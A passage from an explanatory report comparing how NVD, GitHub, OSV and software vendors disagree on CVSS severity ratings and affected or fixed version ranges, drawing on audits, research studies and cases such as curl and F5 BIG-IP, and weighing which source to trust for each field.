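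Attack complexity follows the same pattern. In the June 2026 audit, GitHub rated it high and NVD rated it low for 19 of the 40 flaws. NVD gave the same stock reason each time, that its analyst had found no race condition, no secret specific to the installation and no need to intercept traffic. A race condition is a flaw that attackers can exploit only if two events happen in a certain order. These 19 cases make up about a third of all the mismatches in that sample.

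When NVD analysts don't have enough information to identify a security boundary that the attack crosses, they rate the scope as unchanged, which lowers the score if everything else stays the same.

### CVE-2024-27101, rating by rating

CVE-2024-27101, from the September 2025 audit, shows how several of these habits combine. GitHub and NVD agreed on four of the eight ratings.

| Property | GitHub | NVD | NVD's reason for differing |
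|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network | |
| Attack complexity | High | Low | The analyst found no race condition, installation-specific secret or need to intercept traffic |
| Privileges required | High | None | The analyst found no privileges that an attacker would need |
| User interaction | Required | None | The analyst found no user interaction |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged | It was unclear whether the attack crossed a security boundary |
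| Confidentiality | None | None | |
| Integrity | High | High | |
| Availability | High | High | |

GitHub and NVD agreed that an attacker could alter data and stop the program from working, but couldn't read anything confidential. They disagreed about how hard the attack was and how far the damage could spread. GitHub's vector describes an attacker who already has an account with high privileges, needs special conditions and depends on someone else's action. NVD's vector describes an attack that anyone on the network can carry out alone.

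GitHub's vector needs the changed-scope formula:

- Impact = 7.52 × (0.8064 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.8064 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 5.758
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.50 × 0.62 = 0.953
- Base score = 1.08 × (5.758 + 0.953) = 7.25, rounded up to 7.3

NVD's vector uses the simpler one:

- Impact = 6.42 × 0.8064 = 5.177
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Base score = 5.177 + 3.887 = 9.06, rounded up to 9.1

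So the flaw is high in GitHub's record and critical in NVD's. Changing GitHub's ratings to NVD's one at a time shows how much each affects the score, though the size of each step depends on the order. Low attack complexity raises the score from 7.3 to 8.1, removing the need for privileges raises it to 9.3, and removing the need for user interaction raises it to the maximum of 10. Changing the scope to unchanged then lowers it to NVD's score of 9.1. If NVD had agreed with GitHub that the scope was changed, its score would have been 10, and the two scores would have been further apart.

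NVD's reasons show only that its analyst didn't find the obstacles GitHub had recorded, not that they were absent. Someone deciding between 7.3 and 9.1 would have to check the program to see whether an attacker needs a privileged account, since that rating accounts for the largest part of the difference between the scores.

### Comparisons with vendors and commercial databases

NVD's own pages contained many conflicting scores before GitHub's scores became a common point of comparison. In *Who to Trust?*, a study for the security company VulnCheck, Baines examined 120,000 CVE records with version 3 scores. Almost 25,000 had scores from both NIST and a vendor, and about 14,000 of those pairs (56%) conflicted. For CVE-2023-21557, NIST's score was 9.1 and Microsoft's was 7.5, with no explanation of the difference. RogoLabs later found a similar rate in a different group of flaws, also counting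 only those with two scores.

Baines also checked the user interaction rating for two types of flaw where he thought the right answer was clear. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a web page to run harmful code in a visitor's browser. The visitor has to open the page, so user interaction should be "required". The primary scorer, nearly always NIST, got this wrong for 111 of 12,969 flaws (0.9%), compared with 346 of 2,091 (16.5%) for the secondary scorers. For request forgery, which tricks a user's browser into sending an unwanted command, the error rates were 2.3% for the primary scorer and 6.9% for the secondary scorers.

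This supports NIST on one easily checked rating, but it can't show who is right about attack complexity or privileges. Baines's first example is a flaw in Webmin, a server administration tool. NIST had scored it 9.8 even though an attacker needs to log in first, and Baines calculated that the correct score was 7.2.

NVD isn't fully consistent with itself either. In *The Flaw Within*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues grouped 124,034 NVD entries by the meaning of their descriptions and found inconsistencies affecting 10.44% of them. Three HPE flaws with identical descriptions had scores of 5.5, 7.5 and 9.8. Some of these differences may be justified, because a vendor can publish the same vague description for different bugs. But when NVD is used as the standard for measuring other databases, some of the measured error is probably NVD's own.

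Vendors' ratings can also differ from NVD's because the two use different scales. Croft, Babar and Li (2021), in *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources*, studied 2,455 bug reports about security flaws in the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2021. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 44% of them in a higher severity class than NVD did. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.624, where 1 would mean the same order. Mozilla used its own labels and NVD used CVSS version 2, to which the researchers added a "critical" class for scores of 9 and above, so the 44% reflects differences between the scales as well as differences of judgement.

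In the same study, eight of the bug reports had more than one CVE number, and in five of these cases NVD had given the duplicates different version 2 scores. One bug report led to both CVE-2016-1953, which NVD rated medium, and CVE-2016-2805, which it rated critical. Eight cases are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show disagreement more clearly because the same organisation scored the duplicates on the same scale.

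The 2025 figures come from Sonatype, a vendor that compared others' severity scores with its own. Help Net Security's *What happens when vulnerability scores fall apart?* reports that 64% of that year's CVE records for open-source software had no severity score in NVD. Expert Insights' *Research Reveals Major Flaws In CVE Program* (2025) reports that, among those with a score, about 19% matched Sonatype's severity category and nearly 62% were "over-stated".

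The same article's opening applies the 62% to all open-source CVE records, which can't be right if 64% had no score. If it applies only to the remaining 36%, it comes to about 22% of all records. "Over-stated" here means higher than Sonatype's rating. Sonatype sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial reason to present its ratings as more accurate, and no independent party judged the two sets of ratings. The comparison does suggest that a customer who moves from NVD's scores to Sonatype's will often see a different severity category.

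### Fewer NVD scores since April 2026

In April 2026, NIST stopped routinely adding its own score to flaws that a CNA had already scored. The number of new conflicts should fall because fewer flaws will get a second score, not because experts agree more often.

The rate of conflict is harder to predict, because NIST's analysts still rescore some flaws with doubtful scores, and those flaws are more likely than average to produce a conflict. A project that counts only independent pairs could therefore find fewer conflicts but a higher rate.

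A project's disagreement rate also depends on how it treats missing scores. RogoLabs counts the CNA scores that NVD passes along, although a filter on its ranking of conflicts can leave them out. If GitHub also took its score from the CNA, the two scores will match because they have the same source, and counting them as a pair will lower the disagreement rate.

Suppose vendors have scored 1,000 flaws, and NVD's analysts would disagree with 560 of those scores if they reviewed them all. If they instead review only 200, chosen partly because the scores seem doubtful, and disagree with 160, the disagreement rate among independent pairs of scores is 80% rather than 56%. If a program also counts as second opinions the 800 vendor scores that NVD passed along, the rate is 16%. In either case, 400 scores that an analyst would have disputed go unchallenged.

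NVD's audits don't yet show which effect is larger. The share of matching ratings was 78.4% in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 04/16/2026* (2026), a day after NIST announced the change, and 83.4% in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 07/15/2026* (2026). GitHub and NVD may have started rating flaws more similarly, or NVD may have been checking different kinds of flaws. The June audit shows that NVD analysts were still setting their own ratings for some of the 2026 flaws GitHub had rated, and these usually differed from GitHub's in at least one place.

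NVD's pages also display scores from CISA, so NIST isn't the only source of second scores. JFrog's *When "Critical" Loses Context* lists six flaws from 2026 in Spring, a widely used framework for Java programs. CISA scored them 9.1 or 9.8, all critical, while the vectors in Spring's own advisories give scores between 2.6 and 6.5. For CVE-2026-47890, CISA's score is 9.8 and Spring's is 2.6. JFrog, a security company, picked these examples to argue for paying attention to vendors' assessments, so they don't indicate how often such gaps occur. A critical score on an NVD page may be CISA's, and NIST may never have scored the flaw.

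## How often they disagree about affected and fixed versions

NVD's version ranges often start too early, at least for open-source C and C++ programs. Researchers know much less about ranges that end too early, the more dangerous mistake. No large study appears to have compared the ranges in NVD, GitHub and OSV directly. The evidence instead comes from checks of NVD against program code, comparisons of NVD with older public reports, and tests that treat one database as correct.

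### Wasted upgrades and flaws left in place

A range can start or end at the wrong version, or it can leave out a branch (a separate line of releases that the developers maintain alongside the newest one).

| Error in the record | Effect on someone who relies on it |
|---|---|
| The range starts too early | They upgrade from an old release that never had the flaw |
| The range ends too early, so the "fixed" version still has the flaw | The flaw stays in place |
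| A vulnerable branch is missing | The flaw stays in place |
| A repaired branch is missing | They upgrade from a release that already has the fix |

A late start or a late end has the opposite effect from an early one.

NVD's range of affected versions for CVE-2011-4080, a flaw in the Chrome browser, starts too early. NVD listed versions 1 to 8, but *The (Un)Reliability of NVD Vulnerable Versions Data* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) reports that the faulty code was only in versions 3 to 8. NVD's range may end too early for CVE-2012-1173, a flaw in the image library libtiff. *Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) notes that NVD listed version 3.9.4 as vulnerable, while another database, SecurityTracker, listed 3.9.5. If SecurityTracker was right, anyone who moved to 3.9.5 because of NVD's entry still had the flaw.

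### Checking NVD against the code

Nguyen and Massacci became suspicious of NVD's Chrome data because so many flaws seemed to date from the first release. By June 2012, NVD had 539 entries for versions 1 to 12, and 460 of them listed version 1 as affected. It seemed unlikely that Chrome's developers had introduced so many more flaws in the first version than in the next eleven combined.

To check the entries, the researchers looked for the commit (a recorded change to a program's code) that fixed each flaw. They then searched every version of Chrome for the lines that the fix had removed or altered. If a version didn't contain those lines, they counted it as unaffected. If a fix only added lines, they assumed that every version with the unrepaired file was vulnerable.

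This method worked for 167 of the 539 entries. Most of the rest concerned outside components whose fixes weren't in Chrome's own code history, such as WebKit, which displayed web pages in Chrome. Of the 167 entries, 134 (80%) had errors in their version lists. With the corrected lists, the odd concentration of flaws in version 1 disappeared.

The same result looks much milder in *Cleaning the NVD* (Anwar, Abusnaina and colleagues, 2020), which cites it as an error rate of roughly 25%, or 134 of all 539 entries. That figure assumes every entry the researchers couldn't check was correct, so it is better read as a minimum. Anwar and colleagues audited NVD's dates, names, severity scores and flaw types themselves, but left version data to the earlier studies.

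Nguyen and Massacci found that some NVD entries included versions that were too old to be vulnerable, and others included versions that were too new. They checked only versions that NVD had listed, so they couldn't find vulnerable versions that it had left out. They also asked where the version data came from. NIST said it came from the vendors, but the vendors said they didn't know about it.

#### The 85% result

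More than a decade later, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, found that the range of affected versions started early in most of the NVD records they compared. They took the most recent tenth of the fixes linked from NVD in April 2025 and kept those for C and C++ code, which left 557 fixes from 205 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the encryption library OpenSSL.

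Three of the researchers then looked for the commit that introduced each flaw. They worked out the cause, followed the surrounding code back through the project's history and judged whether the flaw was already present at each earlier commit. They worked independently at first, then compared answers and discussed differences until they agreed.

They also built a program, D-SZZ, to find these commits automatically. It is a variant of SZZ, an older method that looks up the commit that added the lines a fix deleted. SZZ can't handle a fix that only adds a safety check, because there are no deleted lines to look up. In the set of 557, 87 fixes deleted nothing. D-SZZ instead identifies the variable that the fix checks or corrects, finds a nearby statement in the unrepaired code that uses it, and traces that statement back. It found the right commit for 73% of the fixes, but only 29% of the commits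 it proposed were correct.

Qi and colleagues took the commits they had identified by hand that D-SZZ had also found. They looked up the earliest release containing each commit and compared that release's date with the start of NVD's range. NVD's range started earlier in 85% of cases. The largest gap was 9,765 days, or almost 27 years.

The 85% therefore applies to at most about 405 of the 557 flaws. These are the ones the program could trace, and they may not be typical of the rest. If a record marks every version before the fix as vulnerable, its range starts with the project's first release. The gap will then be large for any old project with a recent flaw, so the 27-year gap is less alarming than it sounds.

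Qi and colleagues suggest that this usually happens. CVE descriptions and linked fixes tend to give only the version that contains the repair, so NVD's analysts mark every earlier version as vulnerable. An analyst who doesn't know when the flaw entered the code can reasonably prefer this to guessing a later start, because if the guess were too late, some people running vulnerable versions would think they were safe. So most of the error that Qi and colleagues measured is the less harmful kind. How much work it wastes depends on how many people still run the old releases, which the researchers did not measure.

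The researchers reported 16 of the errors to NVD, in projects such as the Linux kernel, the image program ImageMagick and the communications library PJSIP. NVD confirmed all 16 and changed the ranges. This is good evidence that the manual method works, but they chose which cases to send, so it doesn't show that they were right about the rest. They didn't report more because NVD requires public documentation of each error, with a working demonstration of the flaw or a detailed analysis of the code. That requirement probably also discourages other people from reporting early starts.

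The result covers only open-source C and C++ programs whose fixes NVD links to. It may not hold for JavaScript or Python packages, or for closed-source commercial software. The comparison tested only the start of each range, so it provides no error rate for fixed versions. Qi and colleagues found that NVD's ranges were closer to their own for well-known projects with more orderly release management.

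### Comparing NVD with other reports

Dong and colleagues were the first to measure version disagreements on a large scale. They wrote a program, VIEM, that reads vulnerability reports in ordinary English, picks out the names and versions of vulnerable software, and pairs each version with its product. They ran it on the CVE programme's summaries and on 70,569 reports from five other public websites, covering 78,296 CVE numbers over 20 years. To compare the results with NVD, they expanded each version range into a list of versions using NIST's directory of products.

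Only 59.82% of the reports and summaries gave exactly the same vulnerable versions as NVD. In about 30%, one side listed every version the other did, plus others. In the remaining 10%, each side listed versions that the other lacked for at least one product. Agreement was higher when each product was counted separately, with 78.32% of 389,476 pairs of version lists matching exactly. The rate for whole reports is lower because a report about several products counted as a match only if all its lists matched.

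On reports the researchers had labelled by hand, the match rates calculated from VIEM's output differed from the true ones by less than two percentage points, so the program's mistakes don't explain the result. The type of flaw made a larger difference. In the hand-labelled set, about 46% of reports on memory corruption matched NVD exactly, compared with an average of about 62% for the other twelve types.

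When one list contained the other, NVD's was longer about as often as it was shorter. Dong and colleagues call the longer lists "overclaims" and the shorter ones "underclaims", but both terms compare NVD's list with another report, not with the code. A single entry can have both, as CVE-2005-4134 does. NVD listed every version of Firefox up to 1.5, while the CVE summary listed only 1.5. For K-Meleon, another browser with the same flaw, NVD stopped at 0.9, while the summary included everything before 0.9.12.

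Some of the conflicts were typing errors. For CVE-2008-1862, two sources gave the last affected version of a forum program as 0.22, but NVD gave 0.2.2. For CVE-2010-0364, a flaw in the VLC media player, NVD and the CVE summary gave 0.8.6, but the SecurityFocus website gave 0.6.8. Other cases were harder to explain. For CVE-2000-0773, a flaw in a small web server, NVD gave version 1.0, the CVE summary gave 0.30a, and SecurityFocus gave 0.90, 0.92 and 0.93.

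The researchers also checked 185 software versions by hand for a small set of flaws with especially inconsistent reports. They found versions that NVD, CVE or the other reports had wrongly listed as vulnerable, and vulnerable versions that these sources had missed. Because the researchers picked these flaws for their inconsistent reports, the check can't show how common missed versions are in general.

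As with severity scores, sources may agree because one copied from another. ExploitDB, a collection of working attacks, matched NVD even more closely than the CVE summaries did, and 95.8% of its reports appeared after the NVD entry. Dong and colleagues suggest that ExploitDB's reports may have prompted NVD to update its entries. People writing for ExploitDB may also have taken the version numbers from NVD.

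The study covers 1999 to 2018 and includes neither GitHub's advisories nor OSV. The exact match rate fell over the whole period but rose in the last three years. *Vulnerability Aspects Extraction and Discrepancies Detection across Heterogeneous Threat Intelligence* also reports widespread discrepancies in versions and other details among NVD, ExploitDB, IBM's X-Force database and the Openwall website.

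### How hard it is to find the right range

Two careful people can disagree about which versions a flaw affects even when they have the code. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set of 1,128 flaws from nine C and C++ projects, 717 of them in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, two annotators with eight years' experience separately identified the faulty statements and traced them to the commit that introduced the flaw. They marked every release between that commit and the fix as vulnerable, and a third annotator helped settle disagreements. The work took about half an hour per flaw.

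The first two annotators followed the same instructions but disagreed on 134 flaws, or 11.9%. Their kappa score, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was high at 0.83. Database staff who follow different rules and often work from a short description will probably disagree more often.

Chen and colleagues used the set to test twelve research tools that try to find affected versions automatically, so the scores aren't error rates for NVD or GitHub. An answer counted as correct only if it listed every vulnerable release and no others. The best tool, VCCFinder, was correct for 44.9% of the flaws. Combinations of tools did better but stayed below 60%.

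One wrong release makes the whole answer wrong, which is a strict standard because the flaws affected an average of about 52 releases each. When Chen and colleagues scored each release separately, VCCFinder found 76.6% of the vulnerable ones, and 79.0% of the releases it listed were vulnerable. They also counted how often a tool caught every vulnerable release, even if it listed some safe ones too. VCCFinder did best, catching them all for 68.8% of the flaws.

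Results also depend heavily on the projects tested. V-SZZ, a tool that both studies included, got a release-level F1 score of 76.8% in Chen and colleagues' test. (F1 combines the share of vulnerable releases that a tool finds with the share of releases it lists as vulnerable that really are.) In Qi and colleagues' test, V-SZZ scored 84% on the network program tcpdump and 91% on the text editor Vim, while D-SZZ scored over 94% on both. Qi and colleagues chose these two projects because they are well managed.

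One of the twelve tools used a language model, Llama 3.1 from 2024, and gave exact answers for 40.7% of the flaws. Current models may do much better. Qi and colleagues tested another tool, LLMBisect, with GPT-5-mini. It found the commit that introduced the flaw for 66% of the Linux fixes, but for only 31% to 49% of the fixes in their other three sets. They think it did better on Linux because developers had already named that commit in their commit messages and explained how the flaw arose.

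The tools in Chen and colleagues' test also had trouble with projects that maintain several branches. The 71 flaws in FFmpeg, a video program, had 238 fixing commits, an average of more than three each. Many of these were probably the same repair applied to different branches. Anyone who finds only one of the commits can give a correct fixed version for one branch and leave out the others.

### A missing BusyBox release

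CVE-2021-42384 is a flaw in BusyBox, which combines many Unix commands in one program and often runs on routers and other small devices. NVD and OSV gave the same range of affected versions, from 1.18.0 to 1.33.1. But when a user looked up version 1.30.1, neither OSV's website nor its scanner listed the flaw. OSV had not linked the flaw to every release in that range.

The cause probably lies in converting a CPE range of version numbers into a range of commits in Git, the system that most developers use to track changes to their code. A program that does this has to:

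1. match each version number to a tag, the label that developers attach to a release (BusyBox's tag for 1.30.1 is `1_30_1`);
2. look up the commit that each tag points to;
3. work out which commits lie between the two ends;
4. list the releases whose tags point to those commits.

The matching can fail if developers write their tags inconsistently or forget to tag a release. Working out which commits lie in between is also difficult, because Git doesn't arrange releases by number. It stores only each commit's parents, the commits it builds on.

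Suppose the developers release 1.30.0 and then start a side branch for small fixes, where they release 1.30.1. They later release 1.33.1 from the main branch. Although 1.30.1 comes before 1.33.1 numerically, a program that follows parent commits back from 1.33.1 will reach 1.30.0 without passing through 1.30.1, so it will leave 1.30.1 off the list. This would explain the BusyBox result, but so would a failure to match the tag.

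Sorting by number would keep 1.30.1 on the list even if the developers had backported the fix to it. Neither method gives the right answer for every branch unless someone finds out which branches received the fix.

The two BusyBox version ranges match, but the lists of releases conflict. An error like OSV's can leave a flaw unpatched.

### Fixed versions in NVD, GitHub and OSV

Comparing the three databases directly would first require matching NVD's product names with the package names in GitHub and OSV, and NVD's own names aren't consistent. Anwar and colleagues found inconsistencies affecting 1,835 of NVD's 18,991 vendor names. For example, NVD had listed BEA Systems as both `bea` and `bea_systems`.

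The closest evidence on fixed versions is about the commits that contain the fixes. *Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits* (2025) reports that GitHub gave at least one correct fixing commit for 352 of 373 flaws (94.4%), and OSV for 220 of 248 (88.7%). The percentages cover different sets of flaws, so they don't show that GitHub is more accurate. The study used 12,675 NVD records with links from GitHub and only 697 with links from OSV, so it probably left out most of the records that OSV copies from GitHub.

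These rates suggest that both databases usually identify the right fix, but a record with the right commit can still list the wrong fixed version. To get the version right, someone has to find the first release that contains the fix for each branch. A record with one correct commit also passes this test even if it lacks the commits for every other branch.

### Using OSV as the answer key

Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, come closest to comparing GitHub's version data with OSV's. In March 2026, they queried OSV for known flaws affecting particular releases of Java, JavaScript, Python and .NET packages. From the results they listed 1,000 findings, 250 from each ecosystem, each linking one flaw to one release. They then looked up the same releases in GitHub's database and four other tools and services.

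GitHub returned 948 of the 1,000 findings on the list, a recall of 95%, along with 931 findings that were not on it. Mandl and colleagues report an overlap, the share of GitHub's findings that were on the list, of 54%, averaged across the four ecosystems. Pooling all the findings gives about 50%.

The 931 extra findings are surprising, because OSV imports GitHub's reviewed advisories. They are unlikely to all be conflicts about version ranges. The equal totals of 250 suggest that the researchers stopped at a quota. If so, any further flaws in the same releases would count as extras. Some flaws may also have been counted twice under different identifiers. Mandl and colleagues add that OSV may have been incomplete or out of date.

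Because the test uses OSV's records as the correct answers, OSV gets a perfect score by design, and the test can't detect its mistakes. If GitHub lists a fixed version that still has the flaw and OSV copies it, as could have happened in the earlier invented example, both databases will list the vulnerable release as fixed. The test won't penalise GitHub for this error, and it will count a tool's correct report of the flaw as a false positive.

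The researchers took the releases to look up from OSV's list of findings, so the test leaves out any release that OSV considers free of known flaws. If OSV wrongly lists a version as fixed, that version will often be missing, which makes the test least able to detect the most dangerous error. The test also has little chance of finding ranges that start too early, because the researchers used only recent releases of each package.

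Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement with OSV and did not check the findings independently. They argue that this gave little advantage to tools that use OSV's data. Only one of the five tools, Dependency-Track, could read OSV directly, they say, and they had turned that source off. But their overview also lists OSV as a data source for Trivy, which had the highest recall, at 96%. GitHub had an advantage too, because OSV copies many of GitHub's records.

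The test shows that the choice of source makes a large difference. For the same releases, Mandl and colleagues got 961 of the 1,000 findings from Trivy and 614 from Sonatype's OSS Index service.

A test set that uses any database as its answer key treats that database's errors as correct. Chen and colleagues criticised an earlier test set for taking its "correct" versions from NVD. Where NVD's affected range starts too early, a tool could score well on that set by repeating the error and lose marks for identifying the release that introduced the flaw.

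Like its severity figures, Sonatype's figures on version errors are a vendor's claims, and they seem to be measured against the company's own data. Expert Insights reports that Sonatype found 19,945 false positives and 156,474 false negatives caused by discrepancies between advisories. Sonatype also blames bad version ranges for tens of thousands of false alerts. Its examples include advisories that left out old branches and others that listed fixed versions as vulnerable.

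The article doesn't explain what counts as one false negative. It may be one vulnerable release or one component. It is probably not one flaw, because the 156,474 false negatives are more than four times the number of advisories that GitHub had reviewed by September 2026. If Sonatype also counted releases as missed when NVD had not yet listed any affected products, many of the false negatives would come from missing data rather than conflicting data. The ratio of almost eight false negatives to one false positive would then reflect NVD's backlog more than the accuracy of its version ranges.

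## Which record to believe, field by field

Judging an assistant's choice between two conflicting records requires some standard for the right choice. Four rules are plausible: trust the software's maker, the independent scorer, the database built for the package system in use, or the code. None of these works for every field. Checking the code can settle which release contains a fix, but a severity score also depends on how people use the software.

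### Believe whoever makes the software

OPSWAT, a security company, follows this rule in OESIS, its software for finding vulnerable programs. According to OPSWAT's *How Does OESIS Prioritize the Source of Truth for CVE Reporting?*, a vendor's advisory overrides all other sources on affected versions and remedies. NVD comes second, for products whose vendors publish no advisory, and other feeds fill in the rest. OPSWAT reasons that vendors know their own code, build history and fixes, while NVD and similar databases interpret information that came from the vendor.

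The rule seems to have worked for two flaws in Microsoft's 3D Viewer, CVE-2020-16918 and CVE-2020-17003. Some scanners flagged every version of the program, but OPSWAT did not flag version 6.1908 because Microsoft's range of affected versions started at 7.0.0. OPSWAT reports that a review later confirmed the other scanners' alert was a false positive.

OPSWAT's other example is less convincing. For CVE-2024-54534, Oracle's advisory named only one Java release, 8u441. OPSWAT flags only that release, while some scanners also flag everything before it. OPSWAT concedes that earlier releases may well have the flaw, because Oracle's updates are cumulative. Oracle gave no judgement on those releases, and OPSWAT is treating that omission as a judgement that they are unaffected.

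#### The curl dispute

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, argues for trusting a program's makers on severity too. curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations by his count. One of its flaws, CVE-2022-42915, is a double free, a bug in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice. It can occur when curl makes certain less common kinds of transfer, such as LDAP or telnet, through a web proxy that refuses the connection. In *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels* (2023), Stenberg explains that curl's security team rated the flaw medium, partly because the time between the two releases is so short. NVD scored it 9.8, and GitHub displayed NVD's score.

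Part of this dispute comes from missing data rather than conflicting records. The curl team had stopped using CVSS years earlier, and its own four severity levels account for how common a risky set-up is, which a CVSS base score leaves out. NVD therefore had no curl score to overrule, and its *CVE-2022-42915* notes that the CNA had not supplied one. Stenberg later added to his post that HackerOne, then curl's CNA, had sent some of the project's flaws to MITRE without any severity.

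The rest was a real disagreement about how hard the attack is, and NVD seems to have moved towards curl's view. A mirror of its record, *CVE-2022-42915* (2022), gives a score of 8.1 with attack complexity rated high. MITRE's *CVE-2022-42915*, the official CVE record, includes the same vector. If only the complexity is changed to low, the formula gives the original 9.8. So NVD probably changed only the complexity rating, which is the one that depends on curl's point about timing.

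Even 8.1 is a high score, and other organisations' ratings don't resolve the disagreement. Aqua Security's *CVE-2022-42915* (2022) lists Ubuntu's priority as medium and Red Hat's score as 7.5. Red Hat labels the flaw "moderate", although 7.5 falls in the CVSS band for high. Red Hat's vector differs from NVD's only in requiring the attacker to have an ordinary account.

#### The maker's interest in a low score

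Vendors have a reason to make their own flaws look minor. Greenbone, which sells vulnerability scanners, calls this a structural incentive but doesn't conclude that vendors' scores are generally unreliable. VulDB's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* claims that vendors adjust vectors to reach the impact they want. But in one of its examples, VulDB lowers Microsoft's rating, so if vendors do adjust vectors, the result isn't always a milder rating. Chavarría (2026), in *When "critical" is not critical*, adds that a vendor who always rates its flaws low risks accusations of hiding them.

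F5's original score for a flaw in BIG-IP, its line of network equipment, was much too low. F5 disclosed CVE-2025-53521 in October 2025 as a denial-of-service (DoS) flaw, which lets an attacker stop a system from working. NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) gives the original score as 7.5. In March 2026, new information showed that attackers could run their own code on the equipment, and the score rose to 9.8. By then there were reports that attackers were doing so. SC Media's *F5 BIG-IP APM DoS bug exploited as an RCE* (2026) quotes an engineer's warning that organisations may have put themselves at higher risk by postponing the patch because the flaw was "only a DoS".

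Neither account suggests that F5 understated the flaw on purpose. But the case shows that a vendor can badly misjudge its own product, which is reason enough not to trust its severity scores automatically. The objection is weaker for fixed versions. A vendor gains little by naming a release that still has the flaw, because customers who install it remain exposed and may later find out why.

### Believe the independent scorer

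An independent scorer has no product to protect and can apply the same rules to every vendor. Baines's check of cross-site scripting flaws supports this, since the primary scorer, nearly always NIST, made far fewer clear mistakes than the secondary scorers. A vendor may also score its own flaws inconsistently. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives an example in which Microsoft gave different scores to flaws with identical descriptions, though different bugs can share a description.

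The definition of the base score also favours NVD in some disputes with maintainers. Under FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the base score assumes the reasonable worst-case impact across the environments where people use the product. A maintainer who wants a lower base score because few people use the risky set-up is relying on a factor that the definition excludes.

But NVD's analysts also assume the worst about facts they don't have. Under the policy in NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a flaw published with no details gets a score of 10. FIRST's worst case covers differences between real installations, while NVD's also covers information the analyst lacks. A high NVD score can therefore result from an advisory that gives few details.

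CVE-2023-27536, another curl flaw, shows how far such a score can move. After a user changed a setting that controls how login rights are delegated, curl could wrongly reuse a connection opened under the old setting. The curl team rated this low, and NVD scored it 9.8. Stenberg's *nvd damage continued* (2023) describes how he complained and got the score reduced to 7.2. He then argued that attack complexity and the privileges required should both be high, which would have given a score of 4.4. NVD accepted one of the two changes, and the score fell to 5.9.

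Stenberg doesn't specify which change NVD accepted, but the formula suggests it was attack complexity. If the flaw exposes confidential data and does no other harm, as in his proposed vector, high complexity with no privileges gives 5.9, while low complexity with high privileges gives 4.9. For the other change, NVD asked him to publish the supporting details. He replied that curl's source code was already public and anyone could run it to check.

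CISA made a larger correction with less discussion. Stenberg's *CVSS is dead to us* recounts that CISA scored CVE-2024-11053 at 9.1 in late 2024, although curl had rated the flaw low. Stenberg proposed 5.3, and within ninety minutes CISA had changed the score to 3.4 without explanation. Such a quick drop from critical to low suggests that CISA did little analysis before assigning the first score.

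Both agencies corrected their scores when Stenberg, who knew the program, objected, and a defender of independent scoring can cite this in its favor. Chavarría also acknowledges that overstating an unclear danger is a defensible policy for a database with a broad public audience. But the corrections depended on Stenberg's complaints, and he doesn't have time to contest every score. Other websites may also keep showing the first score long after the agency has changed it.

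The rule is also becoming harder to apply now that NVD adds fewer second scores. In April 2026, NIST also stopped re-analysing every record that changes after enrichment. It now re-analyses a record only if it knows of a change that materially affects its own data. If a vendor finds that a flaw is worse than it first thought, as F5 did, NVD's older rating could stay in place until someone alerts NIST.

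### Believe the database built for the package system

A reviewed advisory from GitHub is a good first choice for the affected version range of a package in a supported registry. These advisories, like the language-specific databases, list ranges by package, so nobody has to translate a CPE name. GitHub's curators also settle disagreements between sources before they publish.

The rule is weaker for severity because GitHub's score may be copied from NVD. In early 2023, for example, GitHub's score for CVE-2022-42915 was NVD's 9.8. The rule also doesn't help with software outside the supported registries, and new advisories may arrive weeks late.

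Help Net Security reports that GitHub responded to complaints about delay by saying that skipping verification would increase false positives on a large scale. That is a fair reason to wait for a verified range, but a user who needs an answer today will have to use something else.

Sometimes the package database and the maker are the same source. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2022-42915*, for example, appears to be a republished copy of the curl project's own record. A developer of scanning software commented under *CVSS is dead to us* that curl's file for CVE-2024-11053 contained the project's severity level, but MITRE's version did not. A program that reads only the central CVE record can't use the maker's severity level if that record omits it.

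### Believe the code

Every record of affected versions is an attempt to describe the code, so the definitive way to find out whether a release contains the flaw is to check the code itself. In the invented example, GitHub lists 2.4.7 as the fixed version and the vendor lists 2.4.9. A programmer can find the commit that repaired the flaw, then look for the repaired lines in the source code of 2.4.7 and 2.4.8. Searching for the commit's identifier isn't enough, because a backported repair usually has a different one. Running a test that triggers the flaw is better than only reading the code, since a release may contain an incomplete repair.

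Most users can't do this. They may not have access to the code or understand it well enough. Even Chen and colleagues' experienced annotators sometimes disagreed, though they had the harder task of reconstructing whole ranges. A dispute between records often comes down to a few releases. Checking two of them for a known repair is much less work than tracing a flaw to its origin, so people can usually settle a disputed fixed version more easily than a disputed start of the range.

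Reading the code can also settle some parts of a severity rating, such as whether an attacker needs to log in. It can't show how many people use a risky setting or what an attacker would gain from a particular company's server. F5's rating rose because people learned more about the flaw, and anyone who had read the same code in October might have missed it too.

### Facts and assumptions

When records disagree about severity, there is often no single right answer, whereas the fixed version has one for each release of each edition of the software. Stenberg argues that no single score can fit all of curl's installations, and that users and distributors should score flaws for their own circumstances.

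CVSS partly allows for differing scores. FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 permits several base scores for one flaw if it affects several product versions or platforms, and organisations can add their own environmental ratings. But some of the disagreement comes from inconsistent scoring. Chavarría cites a study in which 68% of participants rated the same flaw differently when asked again nine months later.

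| Field | What would settle a dispute | Whom to believe until then |
|---|---|---|
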